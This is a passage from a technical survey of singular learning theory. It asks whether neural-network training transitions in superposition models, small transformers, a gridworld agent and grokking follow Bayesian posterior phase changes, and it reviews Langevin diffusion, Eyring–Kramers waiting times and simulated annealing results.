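For the training experiments, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and ran SGD with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In the first set, each run started at a 4-gon with a little Gaussian noise added. They chose these starts so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early and show transitions. Seven of the 30 random seeds produced a transition, and the appendix shows all seven runs. In the second set, 400 runs started from posterior samples at $n=100$. The plateaus in these runs occurred at losses matching those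 of the listed critical points.

Eight different training transitions appeared. Each triple in the table gives the numbers of represented, guessed and silent features. The last column lists the critical sizes found by solving the crossing equation with the paper's coefficients and prior constants. The paper states only one of these sizes, 380, and shows the others as crossing curves.

| Transition | Features before and after | Fall in loss | $\lambda$ | Swap at $n\approx$ |
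|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++---}\to4^{+--}$ | 1, 2, 3 → 2, 1, 3 | 0.049 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| $4^{+--}\to4^{-}$ | 2, 1, 3 → 3, 0, 3 | 0.049 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| $4^{+---}\to4^{--}$ | 1, 1, 4 → 2, 0, 4 | 0.049 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| $4^{++--}\to4^{+-}$ | 2, 2, 2 → 3, 1, 2 | 0.049 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| $4^{+-}\to4$ | 3, 1, 2 → 4, 0, 2 | 0.049 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| $4^{++-}\to4^{+}$ | 3, 2, 1 → 4, 1, 1 | 0.049 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
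| $4^{+}\to5$ | 4, 1, 1 → 5, 0, 1 | 0.035 | 5.8 → 7.7 | 380 |
| $5\to5^{+}$ | 5, 0, 1 → 5, 1, 0 | 0.007 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,593 |

The coefficients in the last row are exact, and the others are estimates. The estimated coefficient also rose at each transition during the runs.

In the first seven rows, one guessed feature becomes represented and the number of silent features stays the same. Silent features stay silent because of the ReLU. If an output is zero for every input, small changes to its bias don't affect the loss on any training example, so the gradient is zero for each example and never brings the feature back, even with random batches. A silent feature becomes a guessed one only in the last row. That run was presumably near the edge of the flat region, where the output could still become positive.

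The posterior has no such restriction. At $n=1000$, the size of the training set, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times as much mass as the 5-gon. Yet Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that this transition may occur, but with low probability per step. To make it, a run would have to revive a silent feature. The $5^+$-gon has no silent feature, but it is a local minimum apart from rotations, so gradient flow can't leave it either. This is the same kind of barrier as the ridge in the two-valley example, although nobody designed this model to have one.

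### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on these observations, the paper proposes the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that the transitions "encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents", meaning posterior transitions between the same two phases. It presents this as a reasonable expectation, not a necessary relation. The hypothesis doesn't require every posterior transition to occur in training, so the posterior's move to the 6-gon doesn't contradict it.

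Chen and colleagues count any swap of two phases in the ranking by posterior mass as an antecedent, even if a third phase holds nearly all the mass. For example, when the 5-gon and the $5^+$-gon swap at about 1,593 samples, the 6-gon outweighs each of them by more than 100 million to one. According to the formula and the published estimates, no phase with a guessed feature has the most posterior mass at any sample size where the formula could be meaningful. All eight training transitions involve such a phase, so none of them corresponds to a change of the leading phase. The order version of the conjecture, in which a run visits phases as they come to dominate the posterior, therefore fails here even if every transition has an antecedent.

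If one ignores the constants, the crossing equation becomes

$$\frac{n}{\log n}=-\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

Since the loss falls in a training transition, the hypothesis then amounts to the claim that $\lambda$ rises whenever training lowers the loss. Murfet made the same point in an online comment, writing that for large enough $n$, the only real obstruction to an antecedent is a coefficient that fails to rise. He added that this would be hard to prove outside toy systems, but that one can estimate and compare the coefficients.

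As in the three-plateau example, each step in a sequence of posterior transitions must, constants aside, reduce the loss less per unit of learning coefficient than the step before. On a graph of loss against $\lambda$, the path slopes down and gets flatter at each step. If training passes through phases in the order of their pairwise swaps, its path must have this shape too.

The three multi-step sequences in the table pass this test, though not all by a clear margin. In the sequence $4^{++-}\to4^+\to5\to5^+$, the loss falls by 0.0292, 0.0286 and 0.0046 per unit of $\lambda$, using the exact coefficient for the 5-gon. The first two values are nearly equal, and the estimate for the $4^+$-gon has a standard deviation of 1.5.

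### How much the test could have shown

The simple version of the test, whether $\lambda$ rises when the loss falls, is very easy to pass in this model. The 18 critical points form 153 pairs with different losses, and in 151 of these the point with the lower loss has the higher estimated $\lambda$. The two exceptions are the $4^{++---}$-gon with the $4^{--}$-gon, and the $5^+$-gon with the 6-gon. The exact values of $\lambda$ for the second pair are equal. Almost any process that moved downhill between these points would have passed, whether or not it resembled Bayesian learning.

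So the eight successes are more informative about the loss landscape than about SGD. In this model, representing another feature usually lowers the loss and also raises $\lambda$, because it fixes more of the parameters. If one could prove such a relation for a class of models, it might follow that antecedents exist, up to the constants, for any optimizer that lowers the loss.

The constants matter most for the early transitions, where the critical sizes are small. Chen and colleagues checked each transition by plotting free-energy curves that included the prior constants and the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. They found the results inconclusive for $4^{++---}\to4^{+--}$ and $4^{+---}\to4^{--}$. For the second, the estimated coefficient rises by only 0.07, with a standard deviation of almost 0.9 at each end of the transition. Without the constants there would be no swap, because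 the right side of the equation is 1.4 and $n/\log n$ is at least $e\approx2.7$ for $n>1$.

For $4^+\to5$, the critical size is 380 with the prior constants and 327 without them. Both figures use a rise of 2 in $\lambda$, close to the difference between the two estimates. Replacing the 5-gon's estimated coefficient with its exact value of 7 reduces the rise to 1.24 and the critical size, with the constants included, to about 237. An error of one standard deviation in the other coefficient could then put the critical size anywhere from about 20 to about 540. A swap probably occurs somewhere in that range, but the formula can't be used to locate it.

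The estimates also have a systematic problem because the samples in Lau and colleagues' method can move to a phase with lower loss. This sometimes happened at very degenerate 4-gons, and the estimates along the training runs came out negative. For the values in the table, Chen and colleagues adjusted the step size for each group of critical points and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had lower loss than the starting point. The resulting estimates are plausible and in the expected order, but they describe the degeneracy around a point as if no path led from it to lower loss. For the three phases with exact coefficients, the tuned estimates are too high by 0.5 to 1.4, an error larger than the estimated rise in some rows of the table.

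Elliott and colleagues later restated the hypothesis for reinforcement learning, with each plateau corresponding to a region around a local minimum. No one seems to have independently replicated the original experiment or published a correction to it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also studies toy models of this kind, but its phases are the final states of trained networks, not stages of a single run. It averages the loss over the last 5,000 training steps and maps how the final state depends on the model's settings.

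Direct posterior sampling has not yet confirmed an antecedent for any of the eight training transitions. Seven of the predicted swaps occur below 400 samples, where the paper advises against relying on the sampled phase shares, and the eighth is between two phases with almost no posterior mass. A sampler restricted to two phases could compare them even when both are rare, and it would not need the estimated coefficients and constants.

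## Transformers, reinforcement learning and grokking: measurements along training

The superposition model has 18 parameters and a short list of named phases. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can have millions or billions of parameters, and no known method reliably samples its whole posterior. Researchers who study larger networks therefore make a more limited measurement, estimating the local learning coefficient $\lambda$ at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a training run.

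### What the estimator measures at a checkpoint

Lau and colleagues' estimator starts a noisy random walk at the checkpoint $w^*$. The walk approximately samples the distribution

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this setup the checkpoint's "local Bayesian model", in which the pull acts as a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint. The estimate is high if small changes to the weights tend to raise the loss, and low if many changes have little effect.

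At a minimum, a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}.$$

This is close to 1/2 when $h$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and close to zero when it is well below. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions in which $h$ exceeds this chosen threshold.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same resolution, $n\beta=30$, at every checkpoint. With the usual choice $\beta=1/\log n$, this corresponds to about 150 samples, although each run trained on 153.6 million sequences.

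So a curve of these estimates over training time is not a sequence of posterior phases over $n$. Between checkpoints the centre $w^*$ moves and $n\beta$ stays fixed, whereas in the sequence of posteriors $n$ grows and there is no centre. Finding which region has the most posterior mass at a given $n$ also requires the losses, coefficients and constants of the competing regions, and the curve contains no information about regions that the run doesn't visit.

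The meaning of the estimate is less clear away from a minimum. Suppose that in one direction the loss could still fall by $\delta$ before reaching the bottom of a quadratic valley. If the pull is weak, the estimate for that direction is $\tfrac12-n\beta\delta$, because the walk drifts to the bottom, where the loss is lower. With $n\beta=30$ and $\delta=0.01$, this subtracts 0.3. In a large network, the contributions from other directions can easily outweigh this, so a stable positive estimate doesn't show that the checkpoint is near a minimum. At a saddle, where $\lambda$ has no agreed definition, the walk stays nearby only because of the pull or because it is short. In Carroll and colleagues' settings, the pull would need several million steps to have much effect, but each walk has 4,000, so its length limits how far it goes.

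### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator throughout the training of two networks. A language model with about 3 million parameters learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A smaller network with about 50,000 parameters learned in-context linear regression. Each input sequence in that task contains examples $(x,y)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, which the network must infer to predict the next $y$.

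They divided each run into stages at the points where the $\lambda$ curve was flat, then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | Rises |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences, uses position | Rises |
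| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads focus on the previous token | Falls |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which continue repeated patterns | Rises |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero whatever the examples | Rises |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples | Rises |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; normalization weights shrink to zero | Falls |
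| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers | Falls |

Each run also had a fifth stage, where they found no significant change. The loss fell over both runs, and $\lambda$ generally rose except in the late stages of the regression model. Repeating training with five random seeds gave the same first four stages in the language model and the same five in the regression model.

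The stages are defined from the $\lambda$ curve, so $\lambda$ is expected to change between their boundaries. The informative result is that the network's behaviour and structure change in the same intervals, including some changes that don't show up in the loss curve. The exact boundaries depend on the smoothing and on the tolerance for what counts as flat. Hoogland and colleagues didn't sample a posterior at different sample sizes, and they say the general connection between Bayesian stages and training stages is not yet understood.

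### A general solution that gives way to memorization

Carroll and colleagues tested the free-energy formula in a way that isn't possible with a single $\lambda$ curve. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression, drawing the hidden rules from a fixed set of $M$ rules. They varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a network on an unlimited supply of rules. All the networks started from the same weights.

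A network can make predictions in this task by two methods. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear rule, works for any rule. The memorizing method works out which of the $M$ known rules generated the examples, so it has a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules. With up to 128 rules, the trained networks ended close to the memorizing method, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. For $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the networks moved towards the general solution and then away from it.

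Carroll and colleagues explain this with the crossing equation. When $M$ is small, memorizing has both a lower loss and a lower $\lambda$, so the posterior should favor it from the start. As $M$ grows, the loss gap shrinks and memorizing needs a more complex network, which raises its $\lambda$. Once this exceeds the $\lambda$ of ridge regression, the posterior should favor ridge regression at small $n$ and memorizing at large $n$. They estimated $\lambda$ for the fully trained networks. The values for the memorizing networks rose with $M$ and crossed the ridge value around the $M$ at which the detour first appeared, but they stopped rising above $M=32$, which the researchers hadn't expected.

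This is good qualitative evidence, because the formula helps to predict which networks take the detour, but the prediction fails at large $M$. The crossing equation implies that memorizing should always be favored eventually, yet with 362 or more rules the networks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the network may be too small to memorize so many rules well enough, that training may have been too short, or that the network may lose its ability to change. They also consider that training may not follow the Bayesian pattern, and leave the question open.

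The timing also fails if $n$ is the number of sequences processed, a check that isn't in the paper. For $M=16$, the loss on new rules was lowest at step 2,570, after about 2.6 million sequences. Ridge regression can't determine a rule in eight dimensions from fewer than eight examples, and with $j$ examples its squared error is on average at least $8-j$ above the noise. Three examples are usually enough to identify one of 16 known rules. For three to seven examples, ridge regression's extra error therefore totals about $5+4+3+2+1=15$. Averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence, the loss gap is at least about 0.9.

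For the swap to happen at 2.6 million sequences, $\lambda$ would have to differ by

$$0.9\times\frac{2.6\times10^6}{\log(2.6\times10^6)}\approx160{,}000.$$

The estimator could not plausibly produce values that large. With $n\beta=30$, the sampled networks would need an average loss more than 5,000 above the checkpoint's, whereas a network that always predicts zero has a loss of only about 8. If the sampled networks did as badly as that network, the estimate would be about 240, and the formula would put the swap at around 2,000 sequences, or two training batches. The true coefficients may be much larger than such estimates, and the formula leaves out constants. But the measured $\lambda$ values can support the explanation only if sample size relates to training time in a way very different from counting examples. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance, and they didn't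 sample the posterior over $n$ either.

### Three policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues made the same kind of prediction for reinforcement learning and tested it. Their agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an $11\times11$ grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. A deep convolutional network trained by policy gradient chooses the moves. Policy gradient makes moves more likely if they led to reward. The paper uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible average reward, in place of loss.

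During training, the mouse typically followed three policies in turn. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with different seeds, the mean estimate of $\lambda$ was 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, while regret fell in steps. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs to maximize the proportion with two transitions.

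In other settings, where future rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones and short paths therefore mattered less, some or all runs skipped the middle policy. The free-energy formula is compatible with skipping. If we put the three mean estimates into the crossing equation and ignore the constants, the middle policy can have the highest posterior probability only if the first transition accounts for at least a third of the total fall in regret. A simpler explanation is that the gradient towards the middle policy is weaker when shorter paths earn little extra reward. Elliott and colleagues didn't sample the posterior at a range of sample sizes, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

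### When the coefficient falls

Stages in which $\lambda$ falls are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the conjecture. If the loss and $\lambda$ both fall from one phase to the next, as with valleys C and D, then, ignoring constants, the earlier phase never has the higher posterior probability, so the training transition has no Bayesian antecedent.

The third and fourth regression stages look like this, because the network's predictions on typical sequences kept improving while $\lambda$ fell. In principle, the constants could still give the earlier phase more posterior mass. But if $\lambda$ fell by 10, they would have to favour that phase by more than $10\log1000\approx69$ at $n=1000$, a factor of about $10^{30}$ in posterior mass.

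Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the fall in complexity. As the normalization weights go to zero, the network's prediction comes to depend on a few internal dimensions, so changes to many other parameters no longer affect the output. For the language model, they suggest only that interactions between attention heads may be involved. They write that falling complexity is "currently not accounted for by theories of neural network development", and call a full account an open problem. Carroll and colleagues found a similar fall near the end of all their runs and suspect that the same collapse of weights causes it.

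In the gridworld, $\lambda$ fell gradually during the second half of the final phase in every run, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues explain this as SGD moving to simpler representations of the same policy. Such a fall need not contradict the conjecture. For example, the loss $x^2y^4$ is zero on both axes. Its local learning coefficient is 1/2 at points on the line $x=0$ away from the origin, and 1/4 at the origin. A noisy run that drifts along this line to the origin would show a falling $\lambda$ at constant loss. The learning coefficient of the whole region is 1/4 throughout, so the run stays within one phase and needs no posterior transition. The value at a checkpoint can therefore differ from the coefficient in the phase's free energy.

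Weights that shrink to zero can lower the estimate sharply without changing the coefficient. For example, an unused pair of weights might have loss $\tfrac12a^2b^2$. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiments, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both about 67. With those values, the pair contributes 1/4 to the estimate at $a=1$, $b=0$. If $a$ also shrinks to zero, the contribution drops below 0.01, but the true coefficient is 1/2 at both points and only the multiplicity changes. It isn't clear how much of the observed fall has this cause. If some of it does, rises in the estimate are also in doubt, because growing weights have the opposite effect.

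### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly while performing badly on test data. Much later, sometimes abruptly, it starts to generalize. The usual example is modular addition, in which the network learns $a+b$ modulo a prime $p$ from a fixed subset of all pairs $(a,b)$. Carroll and colleagues note that their explanation doesn't cover grokking, because in grokking a simpler solution replaces a more complex one.

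Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorizing basin with higher $\lambda$ to a generalizing basin with lower $\lambda$, both with training loss near zero. They derive $\lambda$ exactly for a two-layer network that squares the inputs to its hidden units. Under some genericity conditions, each distinct active hidden unit adds $(3p-1)/2$ to $\lambda$, up to a maximum. With $p=53$ that is 79 per unit, so a solution that uses fewer distinct units has a much lower $\lambda$. They also report that estimates of $\lambda$ along training track the onset of generalization.

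The paper explicitly distinguishes sample size from training time. In this account, $\lambda$ determines which basin the posterior prefers, and the optimizer's dynamics determine when a run moves. This seems the right way to treat grokking. The dataset is fixed, so no new samples shift the balance, and the loss gap is near zero, so the leading terms favour the generalizing basin at every $n$.

A swap is still possible if the constants favour memorization, for instance because memorizing solutions occupy more total volume. Suppose $\lambda$ falls by 5 and the constants favour memorization by 40. The two basins have equal posterior weight at $n=e^{40/5}\approx2981$, and the generalizing basin has more weight at larger $n$. On a fixed dataset, however, $n$ is only an inverse temperature that multiplies the same loss. Cullen and colleagues didn't sample posteriors over a range of $n$ to look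 for such a swap.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to connect free energy to the length of the delay between memorization and generalization. The hypothesis borrows from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the rate of a reaction to its energy barrier. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 53, and 168 grokked. For each of these, he compared the change in free energy between memorization and generalization with the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line had a negative slope but a low $R^2$.

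Lakkapragada calls the result consistent with the hypothesis. But in the printed formula, the time grows exponentially with the fall in free energy at any positive temperature, so a negative slope would count against the hypothesis. The paper also states that this fall is a negative number, which would mean that free energy rises during grokking. If the plot uses the opposite sign, a negative slope fits the hypothesis. Lakkapragada also used the free energy difference between the endpoints in place of the barrier height, although transitions with the same difference can have very different barriers, and left estimating barriers to future work. A second test, on 60 superposition models, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions. Lakkapragada recorded $\lambda$ before and after grokking but drew no conclusion from whether it rose or fell,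 and didn't sample a posterior over $n$.

### Two readings of a rising coefficient

The case for a link rests on a pattern that singular learning theory led researchers to look for, and that they found in quite different systems. As networks improved in language modelling, regression and reinforcement learning, estimates of $\lambda$ mostly rose, and the changes coincided with changes in what the networks did. Carroll and colleagues' result is the most persuasive, because $\lambda$ values from fully trained networks helped to explain the paths that training took for different values of $M$. These results would be surprising if $\lambda$ had nothing to do with training.

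But $\lambda$ could be relevant to training even if training doesn't follow a sequence of posteriors. As in the superposition model, when a network adds structure, more of its weights matter, so any optimizer that lowers the loss by adding structure will tend to raise the estimate of $\lambda$.

The one-feature product model shows that this can happen without a posterior swap. Its loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, and gradient flow from small weights stays near the saddle at zero before it learns the feature. With $n\beta=50$ and $\gamma=100$, the estimate rises sharply at the transition, from about −0.33 at the saddle to 0.25 at the learned solution. As before, the free-energy formula gives no swap for this feature. With a broad prior, the posterior concentrates on the learned feature within a few dozen samples, whereas gradient flow can stay near the saddle for an arbitrarily long time if the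 starting weights are small enough.

This reading explains the rises in the transformers and the gridworld, but it doesn't by itself explain why some regression networks approach the general solution first. They may do so because that solution is quicker to learn. Carroll and colleagues cite a simplified model by Nguyen and Reddy, for a related classification task, in which a network learns to use the examples in its input faster than it memorizes answers in its weights. Memorization would then follow because it has lower loss. A simpler solution may often be quicker to learn, in which case both explanations predict the same order.

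## Langevin diffusion: theorems for a process that samples the posterior

Nothing in gradient flow or SGD refers to the posterior, so any agreement between them has to come from the model or the data. Langevin diffusion is different, because the sample size is part of its definition. It is gradient flow with added Gaussian noise of constant strength,

$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2/n}\;dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. Its long-run distribution is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, which is the posterior for a flat prior with expected loss in place of empirical loss. Theorems describe how this process moves between regions, and they are the nearest thing to the missing theorem.

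### Why the long-run distribution is the posterior

Let $p(w,t)$ be the density of many independent runs. Gradient flow carries it downhill and the noise spreads it out:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\Bigl(p\,\nabla L+\frac1n\nabla p\Bigr).$$

If $p$ is proportional to $e^{-nL}$, then $\nabla p=-n\,p\,\nabla L$, so the two terms in the bracket cancel at every point and the density stops changing. On a compact parameter space, or if the loss grows fast enough at infinity, the distribution of the runs approaches this one from any starting point. To include a prior $\varphi$, one adds $\tfrac1n\nabla\log\varphi$ to the drift.

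A program takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ and then adds Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta/n$ to every weight. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* describes the version that estimates the gradient from small random batches. If $\eta$ decays to zero, the added noise outweighs the batch noise and the iterates converge to posterior samples.

Watanabe's theory uses a different sequence of posteriors. Its posterior at $n$ uses the first $n$ samples, so $L_n$ changes as data arrive. In the diffusion, the loss is fixed and $n$ is only an inverse temperature. On a fixed dataset of $N$ samples, the diffusion samples the true posterior when $n=N$. When $n$ is smaller, it samples $e^{-nL_N}$, which gives each of the $N$ samples a weight of $n/N$ instead of using only $n$ of them.

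In the example with valleys A and B, the loss gap measured on $N=10{,}000$ samples has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 around its true value of 0.01. An error of that size moves the tie from 1,676 to about 1,430 or 2,010, depending on its sign. But the measured gap is the same at every temperature, so the lead changes only once, rather than several times as it can when samples arrive one by one.

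At a fixed $n$, the diffusion doesn't pass through the posteriors for smaller sample sizes on its way to the posterior for $n$. Suppose many runs start from the prior with $n=3{,}000$. Within each valley, their distribution soon matches the posterior for 3,000 samples, but the shares of runs in A and B stay near 99.75% and 0.25% until runs cross the ridge. No posterior for a single sample size has both those shares and that distribution within each valley.

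### How long a run waits at a barrier

Chemists have had a formula for such crossings since the 1930s. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its history and proofs. Let $x$ be the bottom of the starting valley and $z$ the lowest pass to the other valley, with $h=L(z)-L(x)$. Write $H_x$ and $H_z$ for the matrices of second derivatives at the two points and $-\mu$ for the negative eigenvalue of $H_z$. The Eyring–Kramers law gives the mean time to reach the other valley as

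$$\mathbb E[\tau]\approx\frac{2\pi}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{|\det H_z|}{\det H_x}}\;e^{nh}.$$

Anton Bovier, Michael Eckhoff, Véronique Gayrard and Markus Klein published the first full proof in 2004. In the basic case, a smooth loss has two minima and one relevant saddle between them. Neither $H_x$ nor $H_z$ may have a zero eigenvalue, and $H_z$ must have exactly one negative eigenvalue. The relative error is then at most of order $(\log n)^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows.

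In the proof, the mean waiting time is a ratio. The numerator is the integral of $e^{-nL}$ over the starting valley, which is the valley's unnormalized posterior mass. The denominator is the capacity of the pass, a term from electrostatics for how easily the process gets through. A broader pass has a larger capacity, which shortens the waiting time. The waiting time therefore depends on the free energy of the starting valley, but also on the height and shape of the pass, which the free energies of the two valleys don't include.

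The capacity is the same in both directions, so the mean waits from A to B and from B to A are in the same ratio as the posterior masses of A and B. The two waits are equal at the critical sample size. To estimate them, suppose the lowest pass is 0.05 above the bottom of A, and so 0.06 above the bottom of B, and that its curvatures all have absolute value 1. Valley A has six flat directions, so $\det H_x=0$ and the classical formula fails there, but the ratio of mass to capacity still gives an estimate.

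| At $n=1{,}676$ | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier factor $e^{nh}$ | $2.5\times10^{36}$ | $4.7\times10^{43}$ |
| Remaining factor | $1.2\times10^{8}$ | 6.3 |
| Mean wait | $3\times10^{44}$ | $3\times10^{44}$ |

A run relaxes in the squared directions of its valley in about one unit of time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean wait before it crosses to another valley is $3\times10^{46}$ steps, so no realistic run would cross, even though the posterior's mass is evenly divided between the valleys.

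The waiting time also varies widely between runs. As $n$ grows, its distribution approaches an exponential, whose standard deviation equals its mean. About 10% of runs cross within a tenth of the mean time, and about 14% take more than twice the mean. So even when crossings happen at a practical rate, two runs from the same start can make the same transition at very different times, and no fixed function $n(t)$ can match both.

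With three valleys, a plateau's typical length can be far below its mean. In an example adapted from Berglund, a run starts in a valley with loss 0.10. A pass at 0.12 leads to the deepest valley, with loss 0, and a pass at 0.15 leads to a valley with loss 0.05. At $n=500$, ignoring prefactors, a typical run reaches the deepest valley in about $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ units of time. But about one run in three million crosses the higher pass first and then waits for about $e^{50}$ units in the other valley, which raises the mean to about $10^{15}$.

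Berglund's formula describes one transition at a time. *Non-reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure I* (2020) describes a fuller result for two valleys of equal depth, in which, with time suitably rescaled, the process converges to a Markov chain that jumps between the valleys. The times between jumps are random, so a theorem of this kind would give the probabilities of different training histories rather than a single history.

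At a saddle there is no barrier to climb. In the product model with target $s$, start the diffusion with both weights exactly zero, where gradient flow would stay forever. Noise pushes the weights off the saddle, and the instability then amplifies the displacement. A linear estimate puts the halfway time at

$$t\approx\frac{\log(ns^2)}{2s}.$$

With $n=10{,}000$, this is about 4.6 for $s=1$ and 7.8 for $s=0.5$, so the stronger feature again comes first. The noise acts like a small random initialization. Since $n$ stays at 10,000 throughout, these stages involve no posterior transition.

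### Degenerate valleys and degenerate passes

Neural networks rarely satisfy the conditions of the classical law, since their perfect solutions usually form connected sets with flat directions. A degenerate minimum only requires replacing the Gaussian integral over the starting valley with the right volume. A degenerate pass is harder to handle because it changes the capacity. Berglund and Barbara Gentz work out several such cases in *The Eyring-Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (2008). In one, the loss at the pass grows like the fourth power of the distance in one sideways direction. This makes the pass wider and multiplies the wait by an extra factor of order $n^{-1/4}$, which shortens it.

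*Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula* (2022) gives upper bounds on transition times in terms of the geometry of valleys and passes. When the critical points are nondegenerate and there is a single saddle, its bound agrees with the classical formula up to a constant.

Wang and Zhu's theorem allows the most general valleys of the three. It assumes a real-analytic loss with periodic parameters. The loss is zero on exactly two connected sets, which may have singularities, and positive elsewhere. Every lowest route between them must go through one nondegenerate saddle. For a model with $d$ parameters and a starting set with coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$, the theorem gives

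$$\log\mathbb E[\tau]=nh+\Bigl(\frac d2-\lambda\Bigr)\log n+(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}+o(1).$$

As in the competition between phases, a linear term competes with a logarithmic one, but here the linear term contains the barrier height instead of the loss gap. In ten dimensions, a run stays in a set with $\lambda=2$ longer than in a set with $\lambda=5$ by a factor of $n^3$, other things being equal. At $n=1{,}676$ this factor is about five billion, and raising the barrier by only 0.013 has the same effect.

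Their worked example has a circle of perfect solutions, with the curvature vanishing at one point on the circle, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Putting their constants into the formula gives a mean crossing time of about $1.5\sqrt n\,\log n\;e^{0.744n}$. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to valleys A and B, which have different losses and an invented, non-analytic shape, but the estimate in the table has the same $n^3$ factor for the same reason.

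### Raising the inverse temperature slowly

So far $n$ has been constant during a run. To obtain a sequence of distributions, one can let it grow, which turns the diffusion into simulated annealing, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by gradually cooling a random process:

$$dw=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{2/n(t)}\;dB.$$

The Gibbs measure $\pi_n$ is the distribution proportional to $e^{-nL}$. If $n(t)$ rises slowly enough, the distribution of the runs stays close to $\pi_{n(t)}$.

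In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman gave the first proof of convergence, showing that a process on a finite set of states settles on the lowest-energy states if the temperature falls no faster than a sufficiently large constant divided by $\log t$. Bruce Hajek later showed that the smallest constant that works is the depth of the deepest valley that isn't a global minimum. In 1988 Holley and Stroock introduced an argument based on Sobolev inequalities, also for finite sets of states. Holley, Stroock and Kusuoka (1989), in *Asymptotics of the spectral gap with applications to the theory of simulated annealing*, treated continuous diffusions on compact spaces and related the cooling schedule to the spectral gap, which is the rate of the slowest relaxation at a fixed temperature.

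A short version of the argument, for a smooth loss on a compact space, shows what "stays close" means. Measure the distance between the runs' density $p$ and the current Gibbs measure by the relative entropy $H=\int p\log(p/\pi_n)\,dw$. At constant $n$, it decays at some rate $a(n)$ or faster. Raising $n$ moves the target, which can increase $H$ by at most the range $M$ of the loss times the speed of the change. Together,

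$$\frac{dH}{dt}\le-a(n)\,H+M\,\frac{dn}{dt}.$$

For large $n$, the rate $a(n)$ is about $e^{-c^*n}$, apart from powers of $n$. Here $c^*$ is the highest barrier that separates any valley from the deepest one, measured from the bottom of the shallower valley. (If several valleys are equally deep, one picks any of them as the deepest.)

If $n(t)=(\log t)/c$, the relaxation rate is about $t^{-c^*/c}$ and the target moves at speed $1/(ct)$. When $c>c^*$, relaxation is fast enough to keep up with the target, and $H$ goes to zero roughly like $t^{-(1-c^*/c)}$. The probabilities that the two distributions give to any region differ by at most $\sqrt{H/2}$, so this difference goes to zero too. Tracking in this sense is stronger than reaching the lowest valleys. When two valleys tie for lowest, Hajek's constant doesn't depend on the barrier between them, but runs have to cross that barrier for the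 share of runs in each valley to match the Gibbs measure.

This limit alone is of little use for studying phase transitions, because the swaps happen at finite $n$, and as $t\to\infty$ the Gibbs measures have long since settled in the last phase. But the inequality also applies over a finite range of $n$. Suppose the runs start distributed according to the Gibbs measure for some $n_0$, and let $a$ be the smallest relaxation rate between $n_0$ and some larger $n_1$. If $n$ never rises faster than $2\delta^2a/M$, then from $n_0$ to $n_1$ the probability of every region stays within $\delta$ of its probability under the current Gibbs measure. If each phase in turn has Gibbs probability greater than $1/2+\delta$, it also contains most of the runs at that point, so the distribution of this process passes through the phases in order.

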